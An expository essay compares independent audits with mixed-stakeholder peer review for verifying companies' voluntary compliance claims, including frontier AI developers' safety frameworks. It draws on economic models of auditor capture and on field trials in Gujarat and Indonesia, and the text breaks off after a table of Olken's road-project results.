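# Independent audit and mixed-stakeholder peer review as ways to verify companies' compliance claims

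## What is being compared

Independent audit and mixed-stakeholder peer review are two ways of checking whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment. In an independent audit, an outside expert body with no stake in the result beyond its fee and reputation compares the company's conduct with stated criteria. In a mixed-stakeholder peer review, a mixed panel does the checking. A mixed panel is a review team or board with members from at least two of government, industry and civil society (such as non-governmental organisations and campaign groups). A full mixed panel has members from all three.

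Both methods serve voluntary regimes, which are sets of commitments that companies or states join by choice. In *The New Regulators?* (2017), MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center counted 45 such international regimes with more than one group on their governing bodies, most of them in farming, forestry and fishing, mining and energy, or consumer goods. The companies that build the most capable AI models have since published their own safety commitments, and the question of who checks compliance has come up there too.

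"Voluntary" here means that participants choose whether to join. No country has to join the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of legal trade. But a country that joins commits itself to passing national laws that meet the scheme's minimum standards, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015). People disagree about whether checks on AI should stay voluntary. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comment on AI accountability, many respondents wanted mandatory mechanisms, while others thought voluntary commitments to audits would be enough, according to the agency's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024).

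Both methods address a lack of information about whether a company does what it claims. A frontier AI developer (a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability) may publish a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. The people who carry out the policy know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments and rival developers do not. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) add in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the company's own board and senior managers may not know either.

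A company benefits when people believe its compliance claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that careful developers pay for their precautions, while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have little reason to reward the careful developers. Disclosing more information helps only up to a point, because some of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and most take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore need someone to inspect the company from the inside and report the findings in a form they have grounds to trust.

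### An independent audit, step by step

Under the auditee-pays model, a frontier AI developer that wants an audit of its compliance with its own safety framework selects and pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of candidate auditor. The four big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and guard secrets, but have little knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, had that knowledge in 2025 but had never done a compliance review. The paper's more ambitious options therefore pair an accounting firm with specialists.

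The two sides then agree on what the auditor will examine and when. According to Brundage and colleagues, when AI developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The company or a contractor next converts the framework's promises into specific controls that an auditor can test. For example, if the framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) to remain accurate after a model's release, the controls could be that two named staff members monitor the safety case and that a meeting reviews it after every release. The auditor picks a random set of controls and records whether each one exists. Skipping the conversion saves money and lets the auditor grade the framework's sentences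 directly, but the grades then depend heavily on how the auditor interprets those sentences.

The evidence comes in four layers of increasing depth, in the classification that Homewood and colleagues use:

- structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which reveals how the company means to govern itself;
- procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, which reveals whether the processes exist;
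- operational evidence, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs of a workflow, which reveals how people work in practice;
- technical evidence, such as system logs, test results and the auditor's own tests of a model.

An auditor who stops at the first layer can say little about actual compliance. Going as far as the fourth allows much more confidence, but it costs more and increases the risk of leaks.

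Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors before the report becomes final, without letting it steer the conclusions. The auditor then reaches a verdict. The company decides how to respond to a bad verdict unless it has committed to a response in advance, for example by promising to delay a model's release until it has fixed the problem.

What is published ranges from nothing to a detailed report with planned remedies. Technology companies often take a middle course with security certificates, advertising the certificate but showing the underlying report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full text to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

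### A mixed-panel review, step by step

The Kimberley Process has a written procedure for review by a mixed panel that includes all three constituencies (the groups that hold seats on a panel). It is an imperfect model for reviewing a company because it reviews countries and their diamond controls.

The scheme expects each member country to invite a team for a review visit periodically, usually about every five years. If there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, the scheme can arrange an extra "review mission", but the KP Civil Society Coalition notes that the country under review has to agree to it.

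*Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, which Steven Benson wrote for the diamond industry's representative body, explains that the team comes from a pool of experts whom governments, industry and civil society may nominate each year. Nominees must know the scheme's rules and have technical expertise and work experience in the field. A team generally has five members, typically three from other governments and the rest from industry and civil society. No country or organisation may send more than two. The leader should have been on earlier visits and ideally speaks the host country's official language.

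The visit usually takes no more than a working week. An official of the host country coordinates the programme, which may include mines and customs offices. A repeat visit must return to the problems the previous team raised. Afterwards, the team's leader sends a draft report to the scheme's chair and the reviewed country, and the final version goes to the Working Group on Monitoring. The Kimberley Process lists governments of producing and trading countries among that group's members, alongside the industry body and the civil society coalition, so some of the governments that consider a report will later be reviewed themselves.

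Although the review panel is mixed, only governments can make decisions in the scheme, and they need absolute consensus; industry and civil society are observers without a vote, as the World Diamond Council states. Members of the scheme can read the visit reports, but the recommendations almost never become public unless they appear in the closing statement of a plenary meeting. Benson defends this confidentiality, arguing that it permits vigorous debate and that the aim is to get results, beyond naming and shaming. Even if Benson is right, outsiders who want assurance from a Kimberley review have to rely on knowing who was on the team, because they cannot see the findings.

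### Five design choices

The table sets the usual form of an audit beside a Kimberley review visit.

| Design choice | Independent audit, auditee-pays model | Full mixed panel, Kimberley review visit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewers | The company | Governments, industry and civil society nominate experts; the reviewed country must invite or accept the visit |
| Who pays | The company, with a fee that typically rises with the time spent | Arrangements vary between schemes; a dedicated Kimberley fund has helped civil society groups from the global South to join visits |
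| What they may see | Whatever the contract allows, from organisation charts to live systems | Whatever fits into about a week on site, with a host-country official coordinating |
| Who decides | The auditor on compliance; the company on what to do next | The team on its findings; member governments, by consensus, on what to do next |
| What the public can read | Anything from nothing to a detailed report, usually at the company's choice | Very little; reports circulate among members |

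Both methods leave the reviewed party with a good deal of control, since a company can decline to renew an auditor's contract and a country can decline to invite reviewers. Neither method can remove that control entirely while participation remains voluntary.

### Payment conflict and role conflict

Each method has a conflict of interest built into its design. Auditors have a payment conflict because their income depends on the companies they review. Homewood and colleagues warn that wanting to keep large clients can make auditors' reviews too positive, particularly in a market with few clients. The pressure may be greater for a small auditor, since one large client can provide much of its revenue. An auditor that also sells the company consulting or model testing has further income to lose. However, companies tend to seek out reputable auditors, which gives auditors a commercial reason to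 protect their reputations.

To reduce the payment conflict without abandoning audits, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the industry. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

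Reviewers face a role conflict because each represents a group with a stake in the finding. An industry member may hope for leniency towards a business partner or a harsh finding against a competitor. A government official may go easy on a country whose officials will soon review his own. A campaigner's members may expect a critical report. The Kimberley Process addresses this with a rule that team members act in their professional capacity and do not represent their country or organisation. The rule is sensible, but it asks people to set aside the affiliation that got them onto the team.

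An auditor paid by the company under review has an incentive to be lenient, whereas the members of a mixed panel have competing loyalties that are meant to hold one another in check. That requires a rough balance of seats, which many voluntary regimes lack. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that on 40 percent of the governing bodies they surveyed, one group outnumbered every other by at least two to one. Only 7 of 43 had equal numbers from industry and civil society. These figures cover governing bodies rather than review teams, and a head count is a crude measure of influence, but there is much less reason to use a mixed panel if one group dominates it.

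Both conflicts can occur in either method. For example, an organisation with a seat on a panel may take donations from the industry under review, which gives it a payment conflict too.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a company does what it promised, while an adequacy review checks whether those promises are enough to control the risk. Homewood and colleagues treat them as separate exercises, and the difference matters when choosing a reviewer.

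A developer might promise to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the score passes a stated threshold. A compliance reviewer would check whether the developer ran the test before release, whether it tested the version it released, and whether it added the safeguards if the score passed the threshold. These are questions of fact, so reviewers with enough access and skill should reach the same answers even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

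An adequacy reviewer asks whether the threshold is low enough. Part of this question is technical, such as how much a model just under the threshold would help an untrained person. The rest depends on values, because somebody has to decide how large a chance of mass death is tolerable in return for the benefits of releasing the model, and on whose behalf the company may accept that chance. Biologists and machine-learning engineers have no special authority over that decision, and the people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to be heard. This is the strongest reason to give governments and civil society seats on a panel. That reason is much weaker in a pure compliance review, where the panel mostly needs access and competence.

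In practice, checking compliance is hard to separate from judging adequacy when a promise is vague. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2025 version of a framework from the developer Anthropic, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. It is hard to see how anyone could break a clause like that. An auditor who decides what would count as a breach is helping to set the standard, whatever the work is called. Auditors can also openly take on part of an adequacy review. The frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues envisage would verify a company's claims and also evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practice. In that case, whoever wrote the outside standard makes the value judgement.

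### Peer review within an industry, and schemes that mix the methods

"Peer review" can also mean industry peer review, in which staff from other companies in the same industry review a company, with no outside members. US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a board of utility executives, funding mainly from members' dues, and more than 600 industry staff lent for short periods in 2006, many to join teams that visit other companies' plants. Evaluation reports are confidential, although the industry's insurer may read them and plants may show them to the federal regulator (the NRC). An outside council gives advice, but civil society is not represented. Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026)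 that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and that the regulator's chair called its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Several reactor startups are hesitating to join.

INPO's reviewers have the expertise and access to find problems, which is a large advantage. They also come from companies that would all suffer if the public lost faith in nuclear power, so they have a motive both to fix problems at a weak plant and to do it quietly. Outsiders get no independent account of how the reviewers balance the two.

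Few working schemes match any of these descriptions exactly. The 45 regimes surveyed by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center share a design that includes formal decision-making, standards that bind all members, and external auditing. Of the 44 that disclosed who sits on their main governing body, 43 included both industry and civil society, and 19 included governments. Typically, auditors inspect companies and a mixed body governs the scheme. In some schemes the mixed board also uses the auditors' evidence to rule on individual companies, which makes them two-stage schemes. The survey drew on the regimes' own websites and did not test whether anyone followed the design. Even on paper, one regime in five had no power to punish a member that broke its standards.

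A scheme's name is a poor guide to how far to trust its findings. An auditor avoids most of the conflict of interest over payment if the company did not choose the auditor and the fee comes from a common fund. A peer review panel has that conflict if the reviewed company covers its costs, even when many stakeholder groups are represented on it.

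## What economic and political theory predicts

Whether an auditor with a payment conflict gives a false pass depends on how much it would earn by doing so and how much it would put at risk. Whether a mixed panel reports a breach depends heavily on how many members must agree to report it. Simple arithmetic can explain much of both.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has broken its commitment, and knows that the client will leave if the report says so. Let R be the future fees the auditor would lose. Let p be the chance that a false pass later comes to light, and L everything the auditor would lose in that case, including fines and other clients' business. An auditor who cares only about money gives the false pass if

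R > p × L

Suppose the auditor gains R = $300,000 from a false pass and loses L = $2,000,000 if it is exposed. The gain equals the expected loss when the chance of exposure, p, is 300,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.15, so the auditor is better off reporting honestly only if p is above 15 percent. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $200,000, and the false pass leaves the auditor $100,000 better off.

A scheme can change any of the three quantities. If clients cannot dismiss an auditor over a bad report, R falls towards zero. A backcheck, which is a second, independent measurement to test whether the first reviewer reported truthfully, raises p. In this example, backchecking one audit in five at random would be enough, provided that a backcheck always exposes a false pass. Heavier penalties raise L, but only up to what the auditor owns. A small firm that goes bankrupt after losing 1,000 cannot lose more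 than that, even if the penalty is 2,000, so it needs a 30 percent chance of exposure to stay honest.

The condition does not account for conscience, which surely keeps many auditors honest even when they would earn more by being dishonest. It also does not account for auditors who skip the checks. Strausz (cited in full below) mentions a German laboratory whose 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in 2002. The laboratory seems to have been trying mainly to cut costs. Paying such a laboratory from a common fund would not help, because it would still save money by skipping the work.

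### What a reputation is worth

Most of L is usually reputation. Strausz (2004) worked out in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* when the fear of losing its reputation keeps a certifier honest. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with a product. Only the producer knows the product's quality, which lies between 0 and 1. A certifier inspects the product for a fee f, but may instead offer to certify it as perfect in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the product and never again trust a certifier who lied.

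Producers with quality above 2f buy honest certificates. The others sell without one, at a price of f, so each of them would pay up to 1 − f for a false certificate of perfect quality. If inspections cost nothing and the certifier enjoys the full value of a bribe, honesty requires

1 − f ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × f × (1 − 2f)

The left side is the bribe, and the right side is the present value of all future honest fees, where δ is the value today of a dollar of next period's profit. To stay honest at a fee of 0.25, which an honest monopolist would choose, a certifier needs a δ of at least 0.857. At a fee of 0.10 it needs at least 0.918, because the lower fee leaves less future profit to lose. If two certifiers charge 0.25 and split the work equally, each needs at least 0.923.

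Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees, and that one certifier with many future jobs can stay honest at a lower fee than several certifiers who share those jobs. He also shows that the safest fee can be above the monopoly fee. This hardly matters with the numbers used here, because the safest fee (about 0.29) lowers the required δ only to 0.854.

The weak point is the assumption that buyers always discover a lie, which sets p at 1 in the auditor's condition. Someone who eats bad meat or buys a faulty machine may well find out. But if a company skips a promised safety test and no accident follows, people outside the company may never know. If only one lie in four came to light, the future business at stake would have to be worth about four times as much.

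Strausz argues that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act may make it more likely that companies capture their auditors. The 2002 US law separated auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Andersen had approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. In his argument, the separation reduces an auditor's future income, so the auditor has less to lose. The effect depends on where the income comes from. Consulting for the audited client raises R, the auditor's gain from going along with the client, while consulting for other companies raises L, the auditor's loss if it is caught. A ban on consulting only for the audited client therefore looks better than a general ban.

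More detailed reporting has a drawback too. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier who reveals less precise information is harder to capture, because vague results limit the bribes that are feasible. But readers learn less from vague results, and detailed reports may also help outsiders spot a lie, which would raise p. The argument therefore does not settle how much a scheme should publish.

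### Competition and shopping for a lenient reviewer

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate investments and are paid by the issuers who sell them. In the model, an agency receives a private signal that an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and no issuer wants to publish a bad one, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good rating. It inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation, the same condition as for the auditor.

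Here p depends on luck, because investors discover an inflated rating only if the investment defaults. Suppose the agency's signals are right 90 percent of the time and a bad investment defaults 20 percent of the time, while a good one never does. Investors then discover an inflated rating with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a boom halves the default rate, the probability falls to 0.09. With R at 300 and L at 2,000, the same agency would be honest in ordinary years and dishonest in the boom. Bolton and colleagues add that booms bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises the fee an agency can earn from an inflated rating.

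They also make the strong simplifying assumption that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. Readers of a compliance audit may find this much harder, because an auditor who hid a breach can give the same explanation as one who missed it.

Adding a second rating agency makes the market less efficient over a wide range of cases, mainly because the issuer can shop for ratings by asking both agencies and publishing only the better rating. Shopping does damage even if both agencies are honest. If each agency wrongly approves a bad investment 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 19 percent with two agencies and 41 percent with five.

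Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that every rating an issuer requests becomes public. In their model, the upfront fee removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, and disclosure removes the issuer's benefit from shopping for a better one. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into the work, so somebody should oversee its methods. An upfront fee would achieve less for a yearly compliance audit, because the auditor would still hope to keep the client next year, and R consists of those later fees. Taking the renewal decision away from the company would address the problem more directly.

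Both models imply that fewer reviewers are better, but they assume that the chance of exposure is largely independent of the number of reviewers. In practice, a rival's honest report may expose a false one, as Bolton and colleagues acknowledge. A second auditor is therefore useful for checking the first, but harmful if a company that dislikes the first auditor's findings can use the second's instead.

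### The case for seating outside groups

The main theoretical case for involving civil society comes from *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), an article revised as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). It concerns government agencies that enforce the law. "Capture" here means that an inspector comes to share the firm's aims, with or without a bribe. The argument has five premises.

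**Cooperation can beat strict enforcement.** Ayres and Braithwaite use a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. If the firm complies in good faith and the inspector is flexible, the firm removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million. If the firm does the legal minimum and the inspector enforces every rule, it removes 75 tons for $3 million. But a flexible inspector also gives the firm a reason to cheat, because a firm that evades its duties pays only $1 million and removes 50 tons.

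**Close ties between inspectors and firms allow both cooperation and capture.** A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they prosecuted less when they oversaw few firms or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. These conditions favor both trust and corruption, and the prosecution figures cannot show which of them led to fewer prosecutions. Peer review within an industry, as in US nuclear power, has several of the same features.

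**The usual remedies also remove the benefits of cooperation between inspectors and companies.** An agency can rotate its inspectors or bind them with narrow rules. Rotation prevents inspectors and companies from building trust, and narrow rules stop an inspector from accepting a cheaper solution that works better.

**An outside group makes capture more expensive.** Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving the group all the information the inspector has, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take the firm to court. A firm that wants leniency must then win over both the inspector and the group. Suppose leniency is worth 250 to the firm and each party costs 100 to win over. Capturing an inspector alone is worthwhile, but capturing an inspector and two groups costs 300, more than the leniency is worth. Some campaigners may also refuse any amount, and the firm would then have wasted the money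 it spent on the others.

**Rivals can replace a group that sells out.** Members can vote out a captured leader or start a competing organisation. Even a group that doesn't take a seat on a committee can exert some pressure. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee's members knew it might still attend.

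The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the quality of cars, and flour millers could contest the price of wheat. On this view, a role conflict can be useful if the group's interest opposes the firm's.

A voluntary regime provides little of this automatically. A group on a voluntary panel usually has no law under which to sue, and the best substitute is the right to publish a dissent. A firm has no need to capture a group that can neither sue nor publish a dissent, because the firm can ignore it.

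### Captured, outspent or out of their depth

Ayres and Braithwaite raise most of the objections themselves. Companies can capture campaign groups as well as inspectors, and Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the threat of replacing a captured group to prevent this. The threat works only if the group's members and rivals can find out what it agreed to. A panel that keeps its reports confidential removes much of this protection against capture, even if it has other good reasons for secrecy.

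A group may also be too aggressive. Union leaders can win more votes by losing a dramatic fight than by reaching a quiet settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion encourages this behaviour, because a group that cannot tell whether a firm is cheating does best to attack every time. With full information, it can be selective. They cite a study by Scholz of 34 US states in which labour involvement was associated with less effective safety enforcement. But the study measured involvement by counting complaints, and poor enforcement may well have caused the complaints.

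Ayres and Braithwaite consider weak stakeholders the more common problem. In a US experiment with workplace safety committees, managers and workers usually agreed on a solution quickly. When they did not, managers sometimes imposed their own reading of the rules and the workers deferred. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that their scheme fails where the weaker party has neither power nor information, and they want public money to pay for that party's technical advisers. Someone must then decide which groups receive the money. In a voluntary regime, the obvious source of funding is the industry, which would bring back the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay the people who check them.

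Lay members of a review panel sometimes know more than the inspector. Residents of a nursing home, for example, know whether their dinner arrives cold, and they are there all year. Such knowledge is useful for judging breaches that affect people directly, but of little use for technical ones, such as a missing entry in a computer log or a test run on the wrong version of a product. Hired experts can help with those, but the panel is then relying on something very like an auditor.

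*Tripartism* describes its case as "purely theoretical" and calls for others to find out where it holds. Its weakest claim for present purposes is that a firm must capture everyone. This is true only if each group can act alone, as a group with the right to sue can, but panels often decide by vote.

### How many members must object?

In a hypothetical panel of three, each member spots a breach with probability 0.4 if the company has committed one, and wrongly objects with probability 0.1 if the company has complied. In the first case, the members judge independently.

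If one objection is enough, the panel misses a breach only when all three members miss it, so it reports 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 percent of breaches. Under majority rule, at least two members must spot the breach, so the panel reports 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2 percent. If all three must object, it reports 0.4³ = 6.4 percent. The same formulas give the false alarm rates, with 0.1 in place of 0.4 and 0.9 in place of 0.6. The last two columns of the table show the rates when members reach identical judgements half of the time, for instance because they rely on the same briefing, and judge independently the other half.

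| Objections needed | Breaches reported, independent | False alarms, independent | Breaches reported, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78.4% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% |
| Two (majority) | 35.2% | 2.8% | 37.6% | 6.4% |
| Three (unanimity) | 6.4% | 0.1% | 23.2% | 5.1% |

How many breaches a panel catches depends heavily on its voting rule. If members judge independently, a panel that needs only one objection catches most breaches, but one that needs a unanimous objection catches almost none. Majority rule catches slightly fewer than a single member, who catches 40 percent, because each member is more likely to miss a breach than to spot it. If each member spotted 60 percent, a majority would catch 64.8 percent.

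A rule that lets fewer objections trigger a report catches more breaches but also produces more false accusations. Suppose 10 companies in 100 are in breach. If one objection is enough, the panel correctly reports about 8 of them and wrongly accuses about 24 of the other 90. If a majority must object, it correctly reports 3 or 4 and wrongly accuses 2 or 3. Under the one-objection rule, three out of four accusations are wrong, so the panel will not stay credible for long.

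A single honest expert who spots 80 percent of breaches and raises false alarms 10 percent of the time beats the one-objection panel on both measures. If the expert hides one in fifty of the breaches found, the share reported falls to 78.4 percent, the same as the panel's, though still with fewer false alarms. The expert would have to hide 56 percent of the breaches found to report as few as the majority panel. The choice between an auditor and a panel of less skilled members therefore depends on how strong the payment conflict is, which is an empirical question.

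When members' errors are correlated, the three rules give more similar results. If members always reached the same judgement, every rule would give 40 percent and 10 percent, no better than a single member. Drawing members from different constituencies helps if they notice different things, but much less if they all see only the documents the company selected.

A panel member who is loyal to the company can do more harm than one who makes mistakes. If one of the three members never objects, a panel that reports a breach when any member objects still reports 64 percent of breaches. A panel that decides by majority reports 16 percent, and one that needs unanimity reports none. To block a report, the company has to win over all three members under the first rule, two under majority rule and only one under unanimity. Bodies that decide by consensus, such as the Kimberley Process, therefore get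 little of the protection that Ayres and Braithwaite hoped for.

The example leaves out discussion, which could greatly improve the results. A member who finds a missing test record can show it to the others, and they can correct a member who has misread a document. If anyone can inspect the evidence and members are willing to be persuaded, a majority panel could catch nearly everything that any one member finds. This is more likely in a compliance review, where the questions are mostly factual, than in an adequacy review.

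### Predictions to test

A count of adverse findings cannot test these ideas by itself, because a reviewer who reports none may have missed violations, judged them leniently, or reviewed a company that complies. The best tests compare the reviewer's findings with an independent measure of what the company did.

- Auditors whom companies choose and pay should report fewer breaches than auditors whom someone else assigns and pays, a comparison at the centre of a field trial in Gujarat, India. If both report equally accurately, the payment conflict matters less than its critics believe.
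- Auditors should be more lenient towards clients who provide a large share of their income, and stricter when they expect a backcheck.
- Where companies can keep unfavourable results private, published results should become more favourable as the number of available auditors grows. Mandatory disclosure should shrink the effect.
- Panels should report fewer breaches as the number of members who must agree rises. Under consensus, one determined ally should be able to protect a company even when the evidence is strong.
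- Adding civil society members should improve detection where they have their own information and money, and can publish or trigger action without anyone's consent. Where they have only a seat, it should change little.
- Mixed panels should do best with breaches that affected people can see for themselves, and expert auditors with breaches hidden in technical records.

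## Field and laboratory experiments

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on the payment conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and air, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports.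 Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Low prices were also evidence that audits were unreliable. Plants that kept the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, and a plant that only wanted a favourable report had no reason to pay for them.

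The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 as a control group. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
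- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves backchecked 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

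Together, these changes reduced what an auditor could gain from a false pass, made exposure more likely, and increased what the auditor would lose if exposed.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of control plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. About 56 percent of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85 percent as compliant. The difference, 29 percent of all readings, consisted of false passes, so on balance auditors had concealed roughly two-thirds of the violations. They tended to place their invented readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, auditors put 73 percent of control plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

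Under the reform, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported airborne particle levels just under the limit at 39 percent of the plants in the reform, while the colleges found such levels at only 14 percent.

Nine audit firms worked in both the reform and control groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports across the two groups. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a control plant. Evidently the rules a firm worked under mattered a great deal, and the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

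Pollution also fell at the reformed plants. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

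The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

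### What the Gujarat trial leaves open

The trial cannot show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every reformed plant received all four. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, nor does random assignment help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without backchecks, auditors may pocket a higher fee.

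There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the reform. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after declining through the first year. And after the colleges had backchecked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at control plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may explain the changes. The Gujarat results do not prove that auditors will be honest in a voluntary regime that adopts only a common fund, without the backchecks.

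The regulator acted on the results. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, new rules of 23 January 2015 introduced random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work.

Plants in the trial were also legally required to submit audits, and a plant that did not risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The authorities had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Even so, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. A company in a voluntary regime can avoid an audit more easily, since it can refuse an assigned auditor or leave the scheme. If it stays, an accurate report will change its behaviour only if somebody responds to the report, as the regulator did in Gujarat. In a voluntary regime, the response would have to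 come from customers, investors or other members.

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain ten days later. A second team can also check an auditor's account of a company's records if the records still exist, but the auditor's account of what managers said in an interview is much harder to check.

### Bias without lying

The comparison between the gain from a false pass and the expected loss from exposure assumes that auditors know the truth and choose whether to report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a different view from Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who argued in articles from 1997 and 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor biased in this way believes the favourable report, so the threat of exposure may have little effect.

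The Gujarat results count against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the rules changed. But much of the false reporting that the reform removed was probably fabrication of measurements never taken, which unconscious bias can't explain. Pollution readings also require little interpretation. An auditor who must decide whether a company kept a vaguely worded promise has to interpret far more, and may favour the client without noticing.

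Researchers can isolate that kind of bias better in a laboratory than in a factory, because they can give everyone the same file and vary only which side each person works for. The field trial did not do this, so its 80 percent reduction in false passes does not show how much bias the same reform would remove from questions of judgement.

### Auditors and citizens on Indonesian roads

A trial in Indonesia comes closer to comparing the two methods. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested professional auditors and ordinary citizens as checks on theft from road projects in 608 villages on Java. A national programme had awarded each village money to surface a dirt road, and a village's whole infrastructure project typically received about $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the spending at three public meetings.

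Before construction began, Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them that the government's audit agency would certainly audit the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 percent. The auditors came from outside the village, which neither chose nor paid them. They read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials risked public shame even though prosecutions were rare.

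Separately, Olken tried two ways of involving residents. In 199 villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 written invitations to each public meeting, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited and the village head could otherwise invite mainly his supporters. In another 202 villages, the team included an anonymous comment form with each invitation. Residents put the forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read out a summary at the meeting.

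To measure theft, engineers dug samples from ten random spots on each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken's team also built four short roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. Missing spending, the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road appeared to have cost, averaged about 24 percent.

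The table gives the change in missing spending on the main road items, in percentage points.

| Measure | All main items | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

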